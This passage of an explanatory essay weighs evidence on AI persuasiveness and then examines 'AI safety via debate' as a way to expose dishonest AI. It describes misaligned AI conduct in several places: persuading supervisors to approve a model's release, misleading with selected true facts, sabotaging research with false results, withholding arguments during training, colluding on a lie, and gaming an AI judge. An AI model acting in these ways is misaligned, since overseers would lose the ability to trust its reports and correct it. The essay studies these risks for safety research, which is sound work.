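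Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. Still, a lasting shift of about two points from a single chat is notable, and it is hard to explain as participants trying to please the researchers.

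Lin and colleagues found something similar in real election campaigns. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in 2025, they randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with what the participants knew was an AI supporting one of the leading candidates. According to Tadepalli, the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. Participants again seem to have been persuaded mostly by facts and evidence.

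Older studies found AI and human persuaders about equally persuasive on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared the two, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message and could not reply.

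Tadepalli thinks this explains why newer studies, with stronger models in live conversation, find AI ahead. That may be right, but the meta-analysis supports it only weakly. On its own, neither the model nor the format made a statistically significant difference. Conversation had an advantage only in an analysis that considered all the factors together. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this analysis may have fitted noise, since it had only 12 data points. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models. The experiment that slowed the AI down is better evidence that live conversation matters.

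All of these studies measured how much people changed their opinions, which is different from how much they were misled. A person who changes her mind about a tax after reading 37 claims may now hold a better opinion. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that most persuasion works by showing people true evidence that something is in their interests. We therefore cannot infer from a large shift in opinion how readily people would accept a false explanation.

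### Getting anyone to listen

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that it is easy for AI to be persuasive but much harder for it to get people's attention. His article *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) points out that the best evidence comes from researchers who pay people to sit down with a chatbot, whereas outside a study people have to want the conversation. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

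Costs show the same bottleneck. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter it wins over, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. An AI can write arguments for almost nothing, but the saving is limited because most of the money goes on reaching people.

Tadepalli looks for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign used chatbots to canvass by text message, and only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied kept chatting for an hour or more. If a campaign texted 100,000 people and got the same response rate, 1,700 would reply. Even if everyone who replied moved by 13 points, as in the laboratory, the average across all 100,000 would move by only about 0.2 points. An opposing campaign could cancel some of that by texting the same people.

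Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error in one direction could easily hide a half-point gain in the other. AI-generated advertisements also differ from live conversations. An earlier AI Security Institute experiment with more than 42,000 participants found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model.

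Foreign influence operations have done badly too. In OpenAI's first report on groups that used its models for covert propaganda, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that access to a language model does not give a propagandist an audience. It is weaker evidence about the best operations, because OpenAI can report only the ones it catches. Similarly, the bot accounts people notice on social media rarely convince them, but it's hard to learn much from this because people may not notice the most convincing ones.

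In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) similarly concluded that traditional sources of influence mattered more than generative AI in the 2024 elections. Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that if AI were already better than professionals at most kinds of persuasion, industries that depend on persuasion should be adopting it as eagerly as software engineers have. But people in those industries seem to use it about as much as other office workers do. Linch gives this kind of evidence more weight than the experiments, and estimates that AI's broad persuasive ability, including building relationships and movements, is between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional.

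One field experiment counts against the sceptics. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and Linch reports that the accounts changed minds more successfully than 98% of the human users. The accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Nobody had recruited or paid the people they talked to. But users of this forum post their opinions and invite others to change their minds, so the AI did not have to win their attention. The experiment suggests that AI can persuade people in ordinary life once they have decided to listen, but the sceptics think people rarely decide to listen.

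### Whether people are gullible

A longer research tradition holds that people are harder to fool than most of us assume. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier made the case in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). If our ancestors had believed whatever others told them, liars would have exploited them so often that they would have been better off not listening. Since people do listen to one another, he argues, they must have evolved ways to filter what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. Mercier finds that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and that the messages that seem to succeed often tell people what they already wanted to hear.

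Research on political campaigns broadly fits this view. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 randomized experiments on political advertisements and found that the ads had small effects regardless of message, sender or audience. Mercier argues that people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. If so, a patient who ignores sound advice about Tylenol would be more typical than one who believes the story about the coating agent.

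These filters, however, depend on what people already know. Voters can compare a new claim about immigration with opinions they already hold, but a reviewer who reads an AI's analysis of thousands of trial records may have no prior opinion about the result. She can still weigh the reasons, but the AI wrote them. She will judge the AI's competence by its record, which may be excellent, though she has no reliable way to tell whether its interests match hers. With people, she would rely on reputation, a shared employer, and what they stand to lose if she catches them misleading her. It isn't clear that any of these works for an AI.

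There is also some evidence that people lower their guard with machines. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw no point in arguing because they assumed the AI's position was fixed. People may defend their opinions about immigration more strongly than their opinions about when to exercise, but the result undermines the hope that labeling a speaker as an AI would make listeners more careful.

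### Voters and supervisors

An AI could mislead its supervisors without persuading large numbers of people. To get a dangerous model released, it might have to convince only the few people who decide on the release, or the one judge whose verdicts train it. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves note that a misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that a short exchange with someone we don't trust rarely changes what we do about anything important, but long contact with an AI might.

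Much of the sceptics' evidence does not apply to such people. The 1.7% response rate shows that most voters ignore chatbots, but a supervisor's job includes reading what the AI writes, which makes her more like the laboratory participants. She may also hear only one side, unless someone sets up a rival. The fading of the effects over ten months matters if the election is next year, but it is little help to a supervisor who approves a model this afternoon and may not get to reconsider.

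Supervising an AI differs from taking part in an experiment in other ways, some of which help the supervisor. She knows she is dealing with an AI and, if her employer has trained her well, that it may be wrong. She may also know the subject. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowledge reduced the lead without removing it, but knowing about a policy is very different from being able to check a technical result.

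The supervisor can also change the rules of the conversation, which a participant in the experiments could not. If the AI's advantage comes from volume, a developer could limit the length of its explanations, have it make one claim at a time, or give reviewers a day to think. In the laboratory, an AI limited in length and speed was about as persuasive as coached debaters. Those debaters still moved people by almost ten points, so even with these limits the supervisor would face an AI as persuasive as a skilled human advocate. A short explanation of a complex decision would also have to leave out more.

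Long contact with an AI could make a supervisor harder or easier to mislead. Suppose the AI tells her one falsehood a week, and she has a 5% chance of discovering each. After a year, the chance that she has caught at least one is about 93%. Most people who catch an adviser lying stop trusting it, so an AI that lied habitually would probably lose her trust. But an AI that lied only once in the year, about the decision that mattered most, would have only a 5% chance of being caught, and she would have good grounds to trust it after months of honesty. Nobody has tested this with a real supervisor over months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the persuasive effects.

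The AI might also reach her through the people around her, as in the story of the politician and her adviser. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, one reason to doubt that the truth will win out is that people have a poor record of changing their minds when many of those they trust believe something false. Colleagues are normally a safeguard because they judge independently, but they protect her much less if they all get their information from the same AI.

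The AI could also persuade people without lying. Binder expects a very capable AI to be unusually good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to, and then showing the person true evidence of their own benefit. An AI that wanted a model released could truthfully tell a manager that a competitor is ahead and that a delay would cost millions, and say little about an odd result in the safety tests. Mercier's filters are poorly suited to this, because the manager would check the claims and find them true.

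Sceptics have good evidence that AI does not yet sway electorates. They argue convincingly that this is because most people never start a conversation in which AI could persuade them. That explanation gives little reassurance about people whose job is to have such conversations every day.

### Developers' safety frameworks

AI companies also disagree about how seriously to take persuasion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities that the company tests its models for. The first version, from 2023, included persuasion, along with hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and the ability to act autonomously. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

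Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets thresholds at which a model's abilities could do severe harm without extra safeguards. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Akbulut and colleagues at the company have since published a way to test models for harmful manipulation.

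OpenAI began rewriting its framework again in 2026 after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the pressure came from concern about hacking rather than persuasion.

The sceptics' evidence gives some support to OpenAI's 2025 decision if the danger is that someone uses a model to sway the public. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold concerns much the same danger, that of a person misusing the model. A model that persuades its own evaluators to approve it is a different problem, and a company that rates the risk to elections as low could still have reason to test for this problem.

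## The case that competing AIs would expose each other's lies

A supervisor who hears from only one AI has to find the flaws in its argument herself. In a debate, a second, equally capable AI does most of that work and wins by finding the flaws. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

"AI Safety via Debate" starts from the problem of tasks that people can neither do nor check. People can train a robot to pick up a block by showing it how. They can't show a simulated robot how to do a backflip, but they can recognize a good one, so they can train the robot by rating its attempts. When an AI's answer is too hard for people to check, they could ask another AI to point out its flaws. But the second AI may have invented those flaws, and its criticisms may also be too hard to check, so someone has to look for flaws in them too. This process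 naturally leads to a debate that continues until a person can see who is right.

### How the game works

A debate has five steps.

1. Two AIs, which the paper calls Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the AI that said the most useful true thing.
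5. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and training makes both AIs more likely to argue in ways that win.

The reward is zero-sum, so one AI can gain only what the other loses, and neither benefits from covering for the other. To match them in strength, developers can have the same model play both sides. This method, called self-play, is how AlphaZero learned Go. Whenever one side finds a better argument, the other has to counter it, so the game gets harder as the players improve. People couldn't read every debate, so developers would train another model to predict their verdicts and let it judge most of them. After training, users could skip the argument and take the answer from step 2, because an AI trained against a strong opponent should give answers that it could defend.

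Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a person who asks where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns, expecting that no further statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty doesn't end the debate. After two statements, the judge may have been sure of Bali because they had forgotten about the passport, and after three, sure of Alaska because they didn't know about the expedited service.

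A full discussion would also cover Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers, Hawaii and much else, with replies to each point and replies to those. If every statement had ten possible replies, there would be a million possible debates of six statements. The judge reads only one, which can be enough because both AIs make their strongest statement at each turn. If Bob had a better answer to the passport problem than expedited service, he would have used it, so if that answer fails, the others would probably have failed too. Similarly, a beginner at Go can't tell whether a champion's opening move is good, but can count the score after two champions have played the game out. A game between two weak players would be much weaker evidence about the opening move, and the same is true of a debate between weak debaters.

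One line of argument can represent the rest only if the debaters stick to it. If Alice first suggests Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice replies "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Alice has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. An AI can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's points, whereas human competitive debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered. This rule could matter a great deal for persuasion by volume. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders seemed to be more persuasive because they made about 37 factual claims per conversation. In a debate, the opponent could win by showing that any one of those claims was false.

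### Why the proposers expect honesty to win

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Irving and colleagues support this claim with a game they played informally. Two people see a photo of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it decides which it is. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the photo shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits the first one and everything else in the picture, while Alice only has to describe what is there. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals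 it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game if the players knew what they were doing. This is suggestive, but they left formal tests to others, and few disputes about drugs or bridges can be settled by checking one small fact.

If the central claim is true, honesty should also be the best strategy. Suppose an honest AI beats a lying one in 70% of debates, and that two honest AIs, or two liars, each win half. Against a liar, an AI wins 70% of the time by telling the truth and 50% by lying. Against an honest opponent, it wins 50% by telling the truth and 30% by lying. Honesty is better in both cases, so training should push both AIs towards it. They would end up at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. But if honest AIs won only 45% of their debates against liars, training would push both towards lying for the same reason. Debate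 therefore needs honest AIs to beat liars more than half the time with the judge it uses, though in theory a small advantage is enough.

An opponent also changes what a persuasive AI has to search for. An AI without one looks for the explanation that the listener is most likely to accept. In a debate, Alice needs

e* = the explanation e with the highest P(the judge accepts e after hearing Bob's best rebuttal).

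In the earlier example, the user has a 1% chance of accepting any given false explanation, and Alice, the AI, can search 500 of them. Without an opponent, Alice has a 99% chance of finding one that works. If Bob can talk the user out of nine in ten of the false explanations she would otherwise accept, each one has a 0.1% chance of surviving, and Alice's chance of finding one that does falls to 39%. If Bob can talk the user out of 99 in 100, it falls to 5%. So a competent opponent helps a lot, but lying still often works unless the opponent almost always has a convincing rebuttal.

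### What a perfect debate could settle

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that debate could let a limited judge supervise much more powerful AIs. It uses complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them.

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a manageable number of steps, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, even if finding them takes far longer. For instance, a completed sudoku is easy to check even if it was hard to solve. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out which player would win a turn-limited game of Go if both played perfectly.

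Now replace the human judge with a simple program H that runs in a manageable number of steps and says yes or no. Working alone, H can solve problems in P. If one AI can present a solution for H to check, H can settle problems in NP. With two AIs, Alice makes a statement x in support of "yes" and Bob makes a statement y against it. Alice can win on a question q if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

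Alice can make a statement that Bob cannot refute, whatever he says. This lets H settle some problems that seem to be beyond NP, and each further exchange adds to the problems H can settle. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, a perfectly played debate can settle any problem in PSPACE.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 and 73, which add up to 168, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Bob points to the wrong half, Alice has to split that half in two, and so on. After about ten rounds they reach a single number that Alice has counted wrongly, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice tells the truth from the start, Bob loses whichever halves he picks. The judge only has to add and to test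 one number. For primes below a billion, of which there are about 51 million, the debate takes about 30 rounds.

The result depends on strong assumptions about the judge and the debaters. H is a program, so it applies its rule correctly every time and is never tired, flattered or impressed by jargon. Under the theorem, a suitable H exists for every problem in PSPACE, but a doctor or a safety reviewer may not be one. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether AIs could learn to play that well. Finally, the judge must be able to trust the evidence that the debate ultimately rests on. As Irving and colleagues note, two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. They describe the theorem as an analogy and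 say that experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with people.

### Early and recent experiments

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. The debaters could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels to the judge. A search program played both sides, exploring 10,000 possible continuations before each move. It could test how the judge would react to any set of pixels, so both debaters had, in effect, a perfect user model.

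| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, if the liar need not commit | With debate, if the liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit in advance accounted for about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two-thirds of it with four. Without the commitment, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit, so it could wait to see which pixels the honest debater revealed and then steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit fitted them best. The honest debater had to rule out all nine wrong digits at once. Once the liar had committed, the honest debater could choose pixels that counted against one particular digit. A bad choice of digit by the liar doesn't explain the effect, because the researchers played out all nine lies for every image and counted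 the liar as the winner if any of them succeeded. Similarly, a chatbot that had to begin by stating that acetaminophen and Tylenol are different drugs couldn't retreat to a vaguer claim about price when an opponent read out the ingredients.

The lies that still worked tended to be of certain kinds, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing dark pixels where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules did not allow it. This suggests that a debate can fail even when the honest AI knows the truth, if the rules prevent it from showing the evidence.

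The experiment is encouraging about deception that uses selected true facts, as paltering does. The debaters could not fake a pixel, so a liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which real ones to show. The honest side usually won, even against an opponent that could predict the judge perfectly. But the experiment compared debate with random pixels, not with consultancy, in which a single AI would have chosen them all, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from competition. The judge was also a program, so the experiment doesn't show how well debate would work on people who already hold opinions they want to defend.

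Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested more recent models on programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs in 2026. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each answer, and a weaker model judged them. On the programming tasks, selecting the judge's favorite answers reduced accuracy without a critic and increased it with one. Also selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference. These results support the idea that a judge should hear from an opponent, but not yet the idea that training the opponent to win adds anything. The researchers think their questions may have been too easy to show a benefit.

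### Protections built into the game

Some questions are too hard for any debate to settle. To discourage bluffing on these, Irving and colleagues would tell judges to reward an AI that admits ignorance, as long as it can defend the admission. Alice could say, for example, that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. To defeat this claim, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska might offset. Judges have to strike a balance, because the AIs would never answer anything if pleading ignorance always won, and would have to guess if it never did.

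The rules also let each AI choose its own answer, so neither has to defend a false one, as someone may have to in a courtroom or school debate. The two can agree, and if both say Alaska, they would compete to give the more useful reasons for it. Experimenters usually do assign one side a wrong answer, as in the digit experiment, to test whether a liar would lose. In training, no AI would earn a reward specifically for fooling the judge, although one could still learn to do so if it worked.

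Statements are short partly to guard against manipulation. Irving and colleagues think a very capable AI might be able to talk a person into doing something dangerous, but that a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough. If Alice needs many sentences, Bob gets a turn after each one and can win by pointing out what she is doing. For example, if Alice keeps returning to a patient's fear of liver disease, Bob could tell the judge that she has mentioned liver failure three times and has not yet said what is in the tablets. The judge can also penalise Alice for misleading statements that Bob exposes, even if the original question remains unanswered.

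The AI persuaders studied by Hackenburg and colleagues did lose their lead over coached debaters under limits on length and speed. But Bob's warnings help only if the judge heeds them, and the 2018 paper itself lists several reasons to worry about judges, including that people may believe whatever they want to hear.

### Debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE result assumes that the honest AI has unlimited computing power. In practice, an honest AI might be able to win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real system could do, while a liar needs only one plausible story. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents debates that an honest AI can win with a realistic amount of work.

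One example is an AI that drafts legal contracts. Every clause matters, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but lawyers can't read every long contract that an AI writes during training. In the simplest version of the new debate, Alice writes out all her reasoning step by step. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and a person judges only that step. An honest Bob can find any mistake by redoing the work, and if there are no mistakes, a dishonest Bob has no wrong step to point to.

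If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest side needs on the order of T × log T steps to win, which is only slightly more. The number of human judgments stays the same however large T is. Both guarantees hold even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work required of both the honest AI and the judge.

The method also uses cross-examination, in which the judge or an opponent questions separate copies of the same AI that can't see one another's answers. Honest copies will agree because they are describing the same reasoning, but lying copies have to keep their story consistent without knowing what the others have said. This makes it harder to change a lie partway through the debate, as the commitment rule did in the digit experiment.

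People often disagree about individual steps, so a second version of the debate treats human judgment as probabilistic. Suppose a researcher asks an AI whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice reviews the published studies but leaves one out because of a methodological flaw, and she predicts that three-quarters of people would agree the flaw is clear. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. Otherwise, Bob wins.

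In this version, the honest side is guaranteed to win at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise that guarantee to about 98%. The number of human judgments grows with K², where K measures how much small errors in the predicted probabilities can change the final answer. K is small for an average over many people's answers, because one wrong answer barely changes the average. It is large for a question like whether an odd or even number of people said yes, because one wrong answer reverses the result. The method is therefore best suited to conclusions that don't depend heavily on any single judgment.

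This partly answers Yampolskiy, who argued that a complete justification may be too long for anyone to follow. The judge no longer has to follow all of it. But the method only works if a person can understand each step and could, in principle, check the whole argument given enough time.

It also requires the AIs to predict human judgments very accurately, which is the same ability that makes tailored false explanations possible, and it requires those judgments to be right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If most raters believed in the coating agent that supposedly makes Tylenol hard on the liver, an honest debate under these rules would uphold that step of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible, and leave open whether their guarantees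 can still hold when people answer some questions wrongly.

### How little the judge has to read

Even if each debate needs few human judgments, reading it could take a long time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated the fewest bits, or yes-or-no pieces of information, that a judge has to read to reach the right verdict.

Suppose Alice's answer depends on a computation with a million small steps, each of which combines two earlier one-bit values into a new one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. Naming it takes 20 bits, because 2^20 is slightly over a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's result for that step, and the two values that went into it, for a total of 23 bits, and can check the step against a simple table. For s steps the total is log₂(s) + 3, so a billion steps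 would need 33 bits.

The paper proves that this efficiency is general. For any problem that a debate of manageable length can settle, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must still read at least about 20 bits. Letting the judge use randomness hardly lowers this minimum.

The result removes one practical objection to debate, that people would never have time for it, but only under idealised conditions. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the judge looks up a logic table and never makes a mistake. Judging whether a study is flawed takes much more than reading 23 bits. Relying on so few checks also makes each one more important. A judge who would be right about 99.9% of a million steps would still be wrong about 1,000 of them, and a dishonest Bob needs to find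 only one. The paper leaves open how much the judge would have to read if the debaters had limited computing power or the debate depended on people's values, and whether debates between real language models are this efficient.

### From a debate to a safety argument

A developer would need to know that honest AIs can win debates, and would also need grounds for trusting the particular system it had trained through debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for such a system, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. All four researchers, including Irving, worked at the UK AI Security Institute.

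The imagined system is somewhat better than people at AI research, and the company that built it uses it to do this research. It could sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. It runs for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does what would take people a week or two, and then hands over a research paper. The company resets the data centre before the next task, which makes it harder for the AI to coordinate a plan across tasks.

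The argument requires the company to show that training made the AI good at debate, that an AI that is good at debate gives mostly correct answers, that its answers stay mostly correct in use, and that the few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. To keep the AI honest in use, the company would continue holding debates about the AI's work and retrain it on the verdicts. Before relying on a research paper, the company would run several debates about whether the paper contained false claims, and accept it only if it passed every one.

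Two of the gaps in the argument concern the debaters. The AI might deliberately avoid making some of its best arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. A dishonest AI might also use an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither debater can efficiently locate. Buhl and colleagues hoped to solve this problem with a new kind of debate, in which one AI breaks its case into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since described a simpler design with a stronger guarantee, under which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Both designs work only for questions whose answers don't change when those probabilities shift slightly.

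The third gap is the human judges. Their random mistakes should average out over many debates, but the AIs would learn to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring judges' accuracy in fields like mathematics, where the right answers are known, although judges who do well there may do worse on fuzzier questions. They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. If a model stands in for the human judges, the developer must show that it imitates them accurately and is not secretly helping the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

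The sketch covers only low-stakes settings, where serious harm would take many bad actions. It would not justify giving an AI control of something where a single error could be catastrophic. Even for the isolated data centre, the argument "is not strong with current techniques," according to the sketch.

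## The case that debate rewards whatever moves the judge

The AI that wins a debate gets the reward whether or not it was right. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone, so training has to use the judge's verdict in place of the correct answer. Training then reinforces whatever persuaded the judge, which may be good evidence but may also be a vivid example, a confident tone or a claim the judge already believed. Proponents of debate accept this and rely on the opponent to keep dishonesty from being rewarded. Critics doubt that an opponent can always do so. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 study from Google DeepMind, reports that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task, although training against an opponent reduced the problem.

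Debate could teach an AI to give false explanations even if it reliably produced correct answers. Suppose Alice correctly says that a drug is safe. The true explanation is long, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The judge would accept a simpler, false explanation 80% of the time if Bob didn't expose it, but he exposes it in one debate out of five. Alice then wins 64% of her debates with the false explanation and 60% with the true one, so training favors the false one. Bob would have to expose it more than a quarter of the time to reverse this.

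### The inventors' own worries

Irving and colleagues listed ten reasons to worry in their 2018 paper, several of them about the judge. One is belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to dislodge it, because his rebuttal may depend on premises that both AIs accept and the judge doesn't. Their reply is that the PSPACE result points to a threshold. Once judges are good enough, only the abilities of the AIs limit what debate can settle. They don't know whether people are above this threshold, but they suggest ways to get them there:

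- take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges
- give more weight to people who judge well, since psychologists have partly predicted belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness
- change the instructions, since people score better on some science tests when the questions ask what they know instead of what they believe
- use debate only for the kinds of question that people judge well
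- train the judges, or let them practise.

These are research proposals, and some may achieve little. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites earlier work finding that even trained judges show anchoring, hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning. Irving and colleagues expect well-trained AI debaters to learn to influence the judge's bias, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and would hurt otherwise.

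The judge also might not understand the argument. Suppose two AIs disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference. Irving and colleagues hope the judge can check this inference without understanding the words in it, much as anyone can see that if all wugs are daxes and this is a wug, then it is a dax. Alice can't keep moving her complaint to another line, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

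They expect this example to make readers uneasy, because an AI might slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw, and a debate of a hundred statements may be too long for someone who can keep only three in mind. They reply that researchers should test whether people can judge such debates, and study how debates fail when people can't. An honest admission of ignorance would be fine, but successful lies "could be disastrous".

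Irving and colleagues also admit that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both AIs when both were honest, but thought this would make matters worse. Nobody can give the training program an independent definition of honesty, so the AIs could earn the reward by agreeing on a lie. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach an AI to fool whatever scores it. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers training on human ratings, but it doesn't show that debate is safe. A debater practises against a skilled opponent, so a dishonest one might well be more persuasive than an AI trained only on human ratings.

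Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Both AIs might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, since neither encounters any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Training the AIs against older versions of themselves only sometimes prevents this.

### A judge who can no longer weigh the rebuttal

The 2018 paper proposes to counter manipulation by keeping statements short and letting Bob point out what Alice is doing. Irving and colleagues add that developers might notice early cases, for example if the AI that speaks first suddenly starts winning every debate. They concede that this wouldn't help if the first successful manipulation freed the AI from human control.

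More basically, Bob's warning works only if the judge can still weigh it. A judge who has accepted a bad argument can change their mind on hearing a better one, but a judge who has become frightened, worn out or personally attached to Alice may discount everything Bob says, including the warning. Similarly, a malicious message can take over some programs that read it, and a sensible message that arrives later then makes no difference. The game with the photo of a cat or dog supports the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute, but not the claim that manipulation is harder to carry out than to undo. It isn't clear how vulnerable people are to manipulation in short written statements, or how short the statements would have to be to prevent it.

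The rules could let Bob stop the debate before his opponent manipulates the judge. Suppose either AI may ask the judge to read nothing more from its opponent. The judge can't tell whether the request is justified, so a random draw decides the debate, and the AI that asked wins with probability p. If p is 25%, an AI that starts to manipulate the judge gets stopped but still wins 75% of the time. Raising p makes manipulation less attractive but encourages false alarms. A liar who would otherwise win 30% of debates gains by stopping the debate whenever p is above 30%. Keeping p at or below 30% removes that incentive but lets a manipulator win at least 70% of the time, so no value of p prevents both manipulation and false alarms. The judge therefore has to tell real manipulation from false accusations, and a manipulated judge may be especially bad at this.

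### When the judge reasons perfectly

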